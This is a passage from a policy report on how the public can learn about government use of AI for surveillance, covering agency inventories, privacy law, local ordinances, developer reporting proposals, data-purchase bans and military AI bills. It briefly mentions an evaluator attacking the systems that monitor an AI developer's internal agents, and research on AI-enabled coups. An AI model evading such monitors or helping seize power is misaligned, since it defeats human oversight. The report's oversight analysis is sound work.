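The clearest evidence of tools missing from the public inventory comes from a FOIA lawsuit by Just Futures Law and two other immigrant rights groups. According to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), the records they obtained show that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the inventory listed 23. ICE may have been entitled to withhold some of the missing tools, so not every omission was necessarily a violation. But nobody outside the government could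 have known how many were missing. OMB's guidance requires agencies to publish the number of withheld uses only for those with a waiver.

DHS missed the April deadline and updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some changes that removed information and others that added it. For example:

- ICE reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot and deleted its answers about safeguards, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025.
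- CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason and erased the safeguards it had listed.
- ICE revealed that it had been using AI translation since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed the tool, which ICE uses in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed.

The translation entry also named the vendor and described the risks, and Tom Bowman of CDT called it an example of good disclosure. Researchers should save copies of old inventories, because without the January version, nobody could tell from the update that CBP had deleted anything.

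Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can check an inventory against internal records. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April. In September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). DHS's inspector general found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI complied with the rules, Mackler reports.

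### Privacy documents and records requests

Privacy documents are often a better guide to the data an agency uses than the inventory is. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys or develops a system that handles identifiable information, and to publish the assessment if practicable. Under OMB guidance from 2003, an agency also needs an assessment when it systematically adds purchased databases to an existing system, but not when it occasionally looks someone up in a commercial database. National security systems are exempt.

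The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a different document, a system-of-records notice, when an agency keeps records that it retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. The notice, which appears in the *Federal Register*, lists the types of people and records in the system and who may receive the information. Law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from listing their sources. An agency can also rely on an older, broadly worded notice, so it does not always publish a new one for a new AI tool. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most of the people an immigration agency is looking for.

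Agencies sometimes skip or delay these steps. In 2023 DHS's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought phone-location data without first completing the required privacy assessments. US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses a tool that flags asylum applications. According to Mackler, the agency expanded the tool nationwide before DHS had approved the tool's assessment. The agency does not tell applicants when the tool has flagged their applications.

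FOIA requests can yield contracts, invoices, manuals and emails, which are more likely than an inventory to name the model inside an integrator's product. But agencies can withhold law enforcement techniques and suppliers' confidential business information, and a requester may have to sue and wait years. Requests also cannot obtain records that nobody kept. The National Archives has advised agencies that records rules do not apply to AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). An officer could hardly describe a chatbot's analysis that way if it led to an arrest, but could more easily do so if the session led nowhere, even after searching for dozens of people.

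### National security agencies

President Trump replaced the rules for AI in national security agencies on 5 June 2026 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11. The rescinded framework, which accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, required agencies to keep an internal inventory of high-impact uses and prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises NSPM-11 for paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

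NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), prohibits agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It makes agency heads responsible for compliance but adds no limits on surveillance that is already lawful. It gave officials until 3 September to write a governance policy with reporting requirements, which should resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". They do not have to publish the policy or the reports, and part of the guidance will be in a classified annex.

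Outsiders can therefore check much less than they can with a civilian agency. They can read NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they have no public inventory to compare an agency's conduct against. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses of AI, but it must still apply M-25-21's safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements.

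The exclusion in M-25-21 depends on the type of system, so an agency does not become exempt merely by describing its work as national security. The exclusion would not normally cover an unclassified database for immigration enforcement, but if the agency moved the same work to a classified system, the work would drop out of the inventory.

### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires an annual inventory of state agencies' high-risk automated decision systems. The inventory covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions in criminal justice. Because it includes systems that only assist, it should cover many that fall outside the federal "principal basis" test.

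CalMatters found in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had reported having no such systems in the first round. Yet California's prison system uses scores that predict whether people will reoffend. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment agency used an automated tool to look for fraud and stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which were legitimate. The state's technology department relied on agencies to classify their own systems, and broad wording achieves little if nobody checks how agencies apply it.

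The California inventory does not cover cities or counties, so a local police force would not appear in it even if every state agency reported fully.

### Local votes on surveillance technology

More than 20 American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, many of them based on a model bill that the ACLU has promoted since 2016. Typically, a police force must publish an impact report and a proposed policy, and the council must approve them before the force buys or uses a surveillance technology. The force then reports every year on how it used the technology. New York City's version requires publication but not the council's approval. San Francisco requires approval, but in March 2024 its voters let police use a new tool for a year before submitting a policy.

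Seattle's file on i2 iBase, software the police use, shows what such an ordinance can produce. The police published an impact report that names the product and its supplier, IBM, and explains that analysts use it to combine police and dispatch records and display connections among people, vehicles and places. The report also covers who has access, how long the police keep the data, what the software costs and how it might affect different racial groups. A community working group added an assessment, and the city's chief technology officer replied to it. The council approved the software's use in 2022, and the city's police inspector general reviews how the police use it.

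This is far more than the inventory reveals about ELITE, and most of it would have appeared before the purchase if the software had been new. But Seattle's ordinance does not specifically require the police to name an AI model inside a product. If an integrator later added a language model to software the council had already approved, the public would learn about it only if the police treated the change as a material update or an annual review mentioned it.

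What an agency must disclose also depends on how the law defines surveillance technology. Seattle's definition covers software designed or primarily intended for surveillance, which would include the profiling product but perhaps not a general chatbot. San Francisco's covers software that a department uses to process information about individuals, whatever its designer intended, with exceptions for ordinary office equipment.

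### Do the frontier laws override local ordinances?

California's frontier law overrides only recent local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so it does not affect surveillance ordinances. Oakland and San Francisco, which adopted their ordinances in 2018 and 2019 respectively, could require their police to name the model in every surveillance product.

Cities in Illinois have less freedom, because only the state may regulate frontier models there. If Chicago refused to buy from developers that did not disclose their government customers, a developer could argue that the city was regulating frontier models indirectly. The city's best answer would be that it was only choosing its suppliers.

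The federal government has also tried to discourage state AI laws. Mackler describes a December 2025 executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. But the order does not repeal any state or local law, and it directs officials drafting a federal bill not to propose overriding states' rules on their own procurement and use of AI.

### Britain asks for the model's name

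The template for Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has fields for the name and version of the model, which the American inventories lack. It also covers the supplier, the data, the role of human decision-makers and any impact assessments. Since 2024 the British government has required central departments to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. It later extended the requirement to many other national bodies.

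| Register | Who must file | Asks for the supplier? | Asks for the model? | Police and security uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Most federal agencies | Yes | No | Includes police uses, with exemptions; excludes national security systems |
| California inventory | State agencies | No | No | Includes criminal justice, but not local police |
| Seattle ordinance | City departments | In practice | No | Includes city police |
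| British standard | Central departments and many national bodies | Yes | Yes | Local police can volunteer; exemptions for security and law enforcement |

Departments were slow to comply and had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The standard is government policy, not a statute, so a citizen cannot easily force a department to file a record. Its exemptions broadly follow British freedom-of-information law and can cover national security and law enforcement. They still allow more openness than the EU's register, where the public cannot see entries on policing and migration.

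British immigration enforcement also shows the limits of relying on a register. A Home Office tool recommends migrants for enforcement action. Privacy International, a campaign group, learned how it does this from documents the department released in 2024 after a long freedom-of-information dispute.

### The test case

The federal immigration agency would have to list the profiling product in its inventory unless the product was part of a national security system. It would have to presume the product was high-impact because the product tracks locations and monitors social media. The agency could not easily repeat DHS's argument about ELITE, since the model here writes the whole profile. It would also need a privacy impact assessment for the purchased location data. The public might learn that the product existed and which integrator supplied it, but the agency would not have to name the developer.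 It could also withhold operational details or perhaps the entire entry.

The city police would not have to make any of these federal disclosures. An ordinance like Seattle's would require them to publish the product's data sources and get the council's approval before using it. Without such an ordinance, residents might have to rely on public records requests. In California, a state law on licence-plate readers would also require the police to publish a policy for that data, but the policy would not have to mention the model.

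## Proposals to make developers report government use

Agencies rarely disclose which model a product uses, and developers rarely disclose which agencies use their models. Legislators could close part of this gap by adding to developers' duties, from publishing a few contract terms to letting an outside inspector read government contracts. Few of these ideas have a sponsor, because most groups that want stronger frontier laws are concerned with other gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized SB 53 for lacking verification, minimum standards, flexibility and emergency powers, but did not raise government use. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies such as Consumer Reports asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, again without mentioning government customers.

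### Publishing exceptions to the usage policy

The mildest change would require developers to publish every exception to their usage policies that they grant to government customers. Transparency reports must already list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so a legislature would only need to require that they list the exceptions too.

The closest proposal is in Ryan's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It urges researchers and civil society groups to press developers with government contracts to report publicly which provisions each contract includes and which it waives. Such reports would have revealed, without a lawsuit, that the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy allowed offensive cyber operations.

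Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their terms for government contracts, and that governments make this compulsory through procurement or legislation. It also recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. Its summary does not recommend publishing exceptions to the rules, but outsiders would need to know about any exceptions to judge whether the rules worked.

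A duty to publish exceptions would require the most disclosure from developers with strict policies. A developer that bans surveillance but makes three exceptions would have to publish all three, while one that never banned it would have nothing to publish. A legislature could avoid this by asking every developer the same questions about its government contracts, such as whether the contracts allow location tracking.

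### Counting government customers in bands

Developers could also report how many government customers they have, by type and purpose. No one appears to have proposed this in detail, but US law offers a model. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets technology and phone companies publish how many secret national security demands for user data they have received, but only as a range.

A company chooses among four formats, and the more detailed formats require wider bands. The most detailed format separates several kinds of demand and uses bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999, while the least detailed combines all demands over a year and uses bands of 100. In each format, the company can report the number of demands and the number of "customer selectors" they targeted, such as accounts or email addresses. The annual format also requires a delay of at least a year, so figures for 2027 could not appear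 before the end of 2028.

Twitter sued the government over these limits, seeking the right to publish exact figures, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the company in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). The judges accepted that precise numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching.

A report on AI customers would have to be compulsory, whereas the 2015 act only permits companies to publish. It would also need narrower bands, because there are far fewer agencies than data demands. The table uses invented figures to show how one developer's report might look.

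| Type of customer | True number | In bands of 100 | In narrower bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal police and immigration agencies | 7 | 0–99 | 5–19 |
| Military and intelligence agencies | 12 | 0–99 | 5–19 |
| Other federal agencies | 64 | 0–99 | 20–99 |
| State and local police forces | 340 | 300–399 | 100–499 |
| Other state and local bodies | 1,150 | 1,100–1,199 | 500 or more |

Bands of 100 would reveal almost nothing about federal use. A developer with no federal police customers would report the same band as one with 99. If five developers all reported 0–99, the combined total could be anywhere from 0 to 495. An agency that used models from three of them would also be counted three times.

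Narrower bands would show that federal police agencies were using the model and roughly how many. If their number rose from 7 to 21 the next year, the published band would change from 5–19 to 20–99, and a legislator could ask why. But a single new customer can move a total into the next band. If the number of military and intelligence customers rose from 19 to 20, a foreign government that already knew about the first 19 would learn that there was one more. Delaying publication by a year would make that information less useful.

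The developer could also report, as a range, how many customers plan to use the model for a given purpose. Suppose 45 of the 340 police forces had said they would use the model to analyse records about identifiable people. The report would give this number as 20–99. Readers would learn that dozens of forces might be doing such work, but not which ones, whether the work was lawful or how often the model made mistakes.

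Even an exact count of government customers would reveal little about scale, because an agency that profiles 10 million people and one that edits press releases each count as one customer. Reports under the 2015 act address a similar problem by counting selectors as well as demands. The equivalent here would be the number of people whose records the model processed, but developers usually can't see that number, and federal confidentiality terms might stop them from publishing it. The agency could count those people much more easily.

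Sales through integrators would also distort the figures. A developer might count Palantir as one private customer, no matter how many agencies use its products. The law would therefore need to require hosts and integrators to tell the developer what type of customer they were serving and for what purpose.

Outsiders could check developers' reports only roughly. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) tests whether researchers can detect AI use from the text of public government documents, without relying on insiders or agencies' own reports. It recommends reporting overall trends and being cautious about individual documents. The method might show that an agency drafts its notices with AI, but not that it uses AI to write surveillance profiles, which would not normally be published.

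### Widening the risks a framework must cover

A more demanding change would add surveillance, or abuse of state power more generally, to the risks that safety frameworks must address. Developers would then have to count their government customers and also analyse how governments might misuse their models. No one appears to have proposed this amendment to the state laws.

Some research supports the idea. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines systems including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify people as targets. It finds that users can easily neglect or bypass safeguards that depend on their cooperation. It advises developers to assume that governments may repurpose a system after buying it, and to build technical protections into the product. A framework that covered surveillance would require developers to say whether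 they had built in such protections.

Forethought's work suggests a narrower addition, the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. This would fit the existing laws better than surveillance does, because the harm is extreme and a laboratory can test whether a model refuses to help plan a coup. But it would leave out most surveillance, such as an immigration agency's profiling of residents, because that doesn't involve seizing power. The narrower wording might satisfy people who regard mass profiling mainly as preparation for repression, but it would not satisfy those who object to the profiling itself.

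The largest developers seem to favour keeping the present limits in their own proposals. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A draft proposal from Anthropic would let the government block models only if the threatened harm passed the state laws' thresholds for casualties or damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

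Legislators could also delete the federal exclusion, though no one appears to have proposed this either. This would do little about surveillance unless they also widened the definition of catastrophic risk, and it would attract strong opposition because of its effect on weapons and cyber operations. A compromise would keep the exclusion for military and intelligence work but drop it for civilian agencies, including immigration enforcement.

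### Letting an inspector read the contracts

The most demanding option would give an auditor or regulator confidential access to developers' government contracts. Ryan goes further and proposes independent review bodies of technical experts with security clearances, which could check whether the safeguards in a contract work on classified networks. Such a body could have tested OpenAI's statement that its filters let it detect breaches of its Pentagon agreement.

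Developers could report government use even when some details must stay secret. For developers' internal use of their models, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a general summary and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The same approach would work for government contracts. For example, the public might learn that twelve contracts allowed location tracking, while the regulator would see which agencies had signed them.

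A state regulator could probably demand unclassified contracts, but the federal government decides who may see classified ones. A review body for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would therefore need an act of Congress. States could at least share what they collect. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that they exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

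A contract shows only what an agency is allowed to do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because many contracts forbid them to keep the customer's data. It places more emphasis on oversight of the agencies themselves. The companies' limits are a good reason not to rely on developers alone, but contracts would still show an overseer which agencies to examine first.

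### Would a reporting duty violate free speech?

Companies could argue that such duties violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion.

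The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has applied this distinction several times. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. It treated those assessments as compelled speech even though companies had to submit them only to the state. But in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about their prices.

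The main AI case so far also favours disclosure of facts. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

A duty to count government customers should survive a legal challenge more easily than a duty to assess whether they abuse their power. The wording of the categories also matters, because a company would have a stronger objection to labelling a customer's work "mass surveillance" than "analysis of records about identifiable people". A duty to assess surveillance is the most vulnerable option because it resembles the duty in *NetChoice*. The state could answer that a developer would be assessing what its own product does, whereas the law in that case made companies judge other people's speech. *NetChoice* is also a Ninth Circuit decision, which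 courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow.

### Could Congress override a state law?

Several federal proposals would limit what states can require of AI developers. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December Congress did not appear to have passed either, so states could still add a reporting duty. In its letter, the coalition asked senators to set a national minimum and let states go beyond it.

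Whether a state could require developers to report government customers would depend on the wording of any federal law. A rule about who buys a model may not count as a rule about its development, so a state might protect the requirement from the House draft by putting it in a separate law on government sales. If the state added the requirement to its frontier law instead, a court might strike it down along with the rest of that law.

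Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers can comply with Illinois's act by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent. The tests for equivalence concern catastrophic risk, incident reporting and audits. If Illinois required developers to report their government customers without changing those tests, a developer might avoid the requirement by choosing a federal regime that doesn't include it.

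### Retaliation and suppliers outside the law

After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, developers have reason to fear losing contracts if they disclose government work. A reporting duty that covers every large developer would reduce this risk, because an agency could not avoid disclosure by switching to a competitor under the same law. A regulator could reduce the risk further by publishing only combined totals.

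Neither measure removes the risk, because an agency could still favour suppliers that redact heavily or interpret the categories narrowly. Anthropic's court victory on free speech might not help a developer that lost work after filing a compulsory report. That case concerned punishment for criticising the government, and the developer would have a less obvious claim.

Agencies could also turn to suppliers the law does not cover, such as smaller developers, or run free models on their own computers. They would probably still want the best models for difficult tasks, and those come from companies large enough to be covered. But much surveillance work does not need the best models. The best response is to put the duty on whoever sells the finished product to the agency, whatever model it contains. That would cover integrators but not software an agency builds itself.

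### Could the new audits examine customers' uses?

Companies and governments are already creating several channels through which outsiders will examine developers. None of them clearly covers what customers do.

| Channel | Main subject | Customers' uses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Compliance with framework and reporting duties | Indirectly at most |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's controls on its models | Not mentioned in published accounts |
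| Embedded outside evaluators | Models and internal safeguards | No sign that they are included |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Use of AI to develop new AI | Apparently not included |

Illinois's audits offer the best route to reporting on government use. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that they check whether a large developer complies with the act and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. But the audits also cover transparency reports, which must state a model's intended uses and general restrictions. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the act gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. An auditor could argue that this includes government contracts, because they would show whether the published uses and restrictions were accurate.

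The developer could reply that an exception for one agency is not a general restriction and so has no place in the report. Even if the auditor won that argument, the developer could require the auditor to read the contracts on its premises and take no notes. The developer would then publish a redacted audit report, and state officials who asked for a copy would also get a redacted one.

The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, focuses instead on controls on models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An external auditor will assess whether those controls work. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but the commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors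 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The government would also have a conflict of interest if it asked these auditors to examine its own use of the models. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's restrictions. The administration has also been secretive about related policy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that by mid-October it had still not released its framework for reviewing new models.

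**Embedded evaluators** have closer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Charnock and colleagues report that in earlier work at Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator might come across a government contract while doing such work, but checking how the customer uses the model would be a different job. Both companies can also redact some confidential information from evaluators' reports.

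Americans for Responsible Innovation's October proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, but not how governments use those models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes how such disclosure could work. Developers would send the government confidential reports every quarter and after any material change, and the public would get an annual summary. Congress could add information about government customers to those reports without creating a new system.

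Bills in Congress might leave room for a duty to report government use. A House bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), working with other federal bodies, to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate measure that the FTC would also enforce. If Congress left the details to the FTC, the commission might be able to ask developers about government use, but it would be asking about other parts of the federal government, so a clear instruction in the statute would be more reliable.

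### The test case

The public would not learn of the profiling from any of these audits or proposals, in either version of the test case. A report that gave customer numbers in narrow bands might count the immigration agency among 5–19 federal police and immigration customers, and the city force among 100–499 local ones, but only if the integrator told the developer whom it was serving. A duty to assess surveillance would cover the city's profiling, but it would cover the federal agency's only if that profiling was unlawful or the legislature had also deleted the federal exclusion. An inspector who could read only the developer's contracts would find none with either customer, because both bought the product from the integrator.

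## Proposals to restrict agencies and the data they buy

An alternative to imposing reporting duties on developers is to regulate which data an agency may buy and how it may search the data it holds, whichever model it uses. Unlike reporting duties, these rules would restrict what the agency can do. In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) favours such rules because they restrain the government without restricting AI development and would still apply when the technology changes.

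### Why buying data avoids the warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. For decades the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in records they share with a company. It applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

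The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. But the act does not cover a data broker that gets similar information from a weather app. An agency that would need a court order to demand location records from a phone company can therefore buy much the same information from a broker.

The law does even less to limit how agencies analyse data. Once an agency lawfully holds data, courts have generally not treated looking through it again as a new search. The Privacy Act restricts the records agencies can keep of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which would include many social media posts, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that ICE also receives taxpayer, Medicaid and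 air passenger data from other agencies.

### How far *Carpenter* reaches

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because people take their phones almost everywhere and can hardly avoid carrying one. It left open whether police also needed a warrant for records covering a shorter period.

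Police investigating a robbery required Google to produce records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that this was a search, however short the period. The government had argued that users chose to turn on Google's location history. The Court replied that Google repeatedly prompts users to turn it on, and that they do not share the data in any ordinary sense. Police can still get such records with a valid warrant (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*).

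In both cases police demanded the data, so neither decided whether an agency may buy it. *Chatrie* helps people who object to purchases, because the Court found an expectation of privacy in the location information itself. If people keep that expectation when Google stores the data, there seems little reason for them to lose it when a broker sells the data. Agencies can answer that a purchase forces nobody to hand over anything, that police may normally buy what the public can buy, and that records on open sale are no longer private. The objectors now seem to have the better argument, but an agency can keep buying until a court or Congress stops it.

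*Carpenter* is less helpful for the other data in the test case. People generally have no expectation of privacy in a public post, or in a single sighting of their car on a public road. They may have one in a large enough collection of sightings. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against an aerial photography programme that let police reconstruct people's movements across the city. Someone profiled from millions of licence-plate reads could make the same argument, though that ruling binds only a few states.

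### A ban on buying the records

The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not act on it. The House's version would forbid police and intelligence agencies to pay a third party for records about people's communications, online accounts or devices, including their locations. The ban would also cover anonymised records that someone could link back to a person. An agency that wanted the records would need a court order, as it would to demand them from a phone company.

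The ban would bind federal, state and local police, and would protect anyone in the United States, whatever their immigration status. Other agencies could not buy the records and pass them to the police. The bill exempts public government records and posts that people have made public themselves. The ban would probably not cover licence-plate reads either, because they come from roadside cameras rather than from anyone's account or device.

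A breach of this ban would be easier to detect than misuse of a model, because a purchase leaves invoices and often an entry in public spending records. The bill would also prohibit using the purchased records as evidence in any official proceeding. That would matter in deportation cases, where the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) usually allows evidence from an unconstitutional search.

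The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so both chambers would have to pass a new one, although Matthew Guariglia of EFF told Nazzaro in March 2026 that the Senate could take it up "tomorrow". Congress has restricted such sales before. In 2024 it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it did not bar sales to American agencies.

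Another option is to ban the sale of the data to any buyer. In the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, John Peluso, a conservative policy analyst, argues that the most effective way to prevent mass surveillance is to keep the most invasive data off the market. He warns gun owners that the government could use AI to build a gun registry from purchased records. A ban on sales would affect advertisers and app makers as well as brokers, so businesses would probably oppose it more than a ban on government purchases.

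Neither ban would affect data the government already holds, so Huddleston also proposes limits on reusing it. These would be modelled on a 2002 law that stops agencies from disclosing statistical data that identifies people unless they consent. A similar rule for other records could prevent ICE from using medical or tax data that people gave to the government for a different purpose.

### Section 702 and the search for Americans' messages

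Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This collection includes messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI and other agencies can search without a warrant.

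Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026 after a long dispute over privacy and who should lead the intelligence agencies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*. Collection continues under a one-year certification that a secret court approved in March. It can run until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

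More than 25 civil society groups want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before they search the collected data for Americans' private communications. The rule would apply to the few agencies that can search the raw data. A similar amendment, with exceptions for emergencies, people who consented and searches for known malicious software, failed in the House in 2024 on a 212-212 tie.

Breaches of this rule would have a fair chance of being discovered, because the FBI already records and counts its searches for Americans. The number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says it "slightly increased".

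AI could make these counts less meaningful. The statute defines a search as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. Typing an American's name is plainly a search. But if a model scans every message in the database and flags the suspicious ones, the agency might argue that nobody used a search term. A new warrant rule should therefore cover any automated review that picks out Americans, not only searches by name.

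Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to complete the renewal before the new Congress meets. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Himes expects it to pass a "very different" version. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill.

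### Bills on military AI

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to several proposals to put limits on surveillance into law.

| Proposal (2026) | Rule on domestic surveillance | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin), March | AI monitoring or targeting needs an individual legal basis | Introduced |
| Responsible AI Defense Act (Coons and Reed), June | No mass surveillance of people inside the United States | Basis for the Senate committee's text |
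| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June | No monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of individuals in the United States | Approved by the committee |
| House amendment (Foushee), June | No AI surveillance that would need a warrant if police did it | Submitted |

The AI Guardrails Act sets the clearest test for when monitoring is allowed. According to congress.wiki's summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the United States without an individualised legal basis. An agency cannot have an individual reason to watch each of 10 million people, so the test would rule out mass profiling without the bill having to define it.

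The Coons and Reed bill protects "persons inside the United States", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). That includes immigrants without legal status, whom OpenAI's Pentagon agreement probably leaves out. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the resulting ban in broad terms. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. This lack of detail would give Pentagon lawyers more room to interpret the draft.

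The committee's draft would also create a central record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record might include a case where a model searched the wrong database, but not necessarily a surveillance programme that worked as officers intended. The states' incident reporting for developers has the same weakness.

Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would deny funding for prohibited uses. It covers "profiling" and "predictive analytics" as well as tracking, and its surveillance ban applies to AI systems of any size. It makes exceptions for cyber defence and lawful foreign intelligence. The Pentagon would have to review its AI risks, report to Congress within 180 days and publish an unclassified summary.

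The amendment's main test is weaker than it looks. The amendment bans AI surveillance that would need a warrant if police did it, or that would break the Privacy Act or a Pentagon privacy directive. If police can buy location data without a warrant, the warrant condition does not stop the Pentagon from analysing purchased data with AI. The amendment would become much stronger if courts extended *Chatrie* to purchases.

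All four proposals apply to the Defense Department, and none would bind ICE or a city police force.

### State limits on police

States can regulate their own police without an act of Congress. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its government bodies from buying location data and other sensitive electronic records without court approval or the person's consent. California's electronic privacy law requires a warrant when police compel a company to produce such data, but it probably does not cover data the company sells voluntarily.

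Some states restrict how long police keep data or what they do with it. New Hampshire police must delete a licence-plate read within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for, which leaves almost nothing for a model to analyse later. Washington police need a warrant to track someone persistently with facial recognition, except in an emergency or when they have a court order to find a missing person. Judges there must report each year on the warrants they grant and refuse, which creates a record of use that does not depend on the police.

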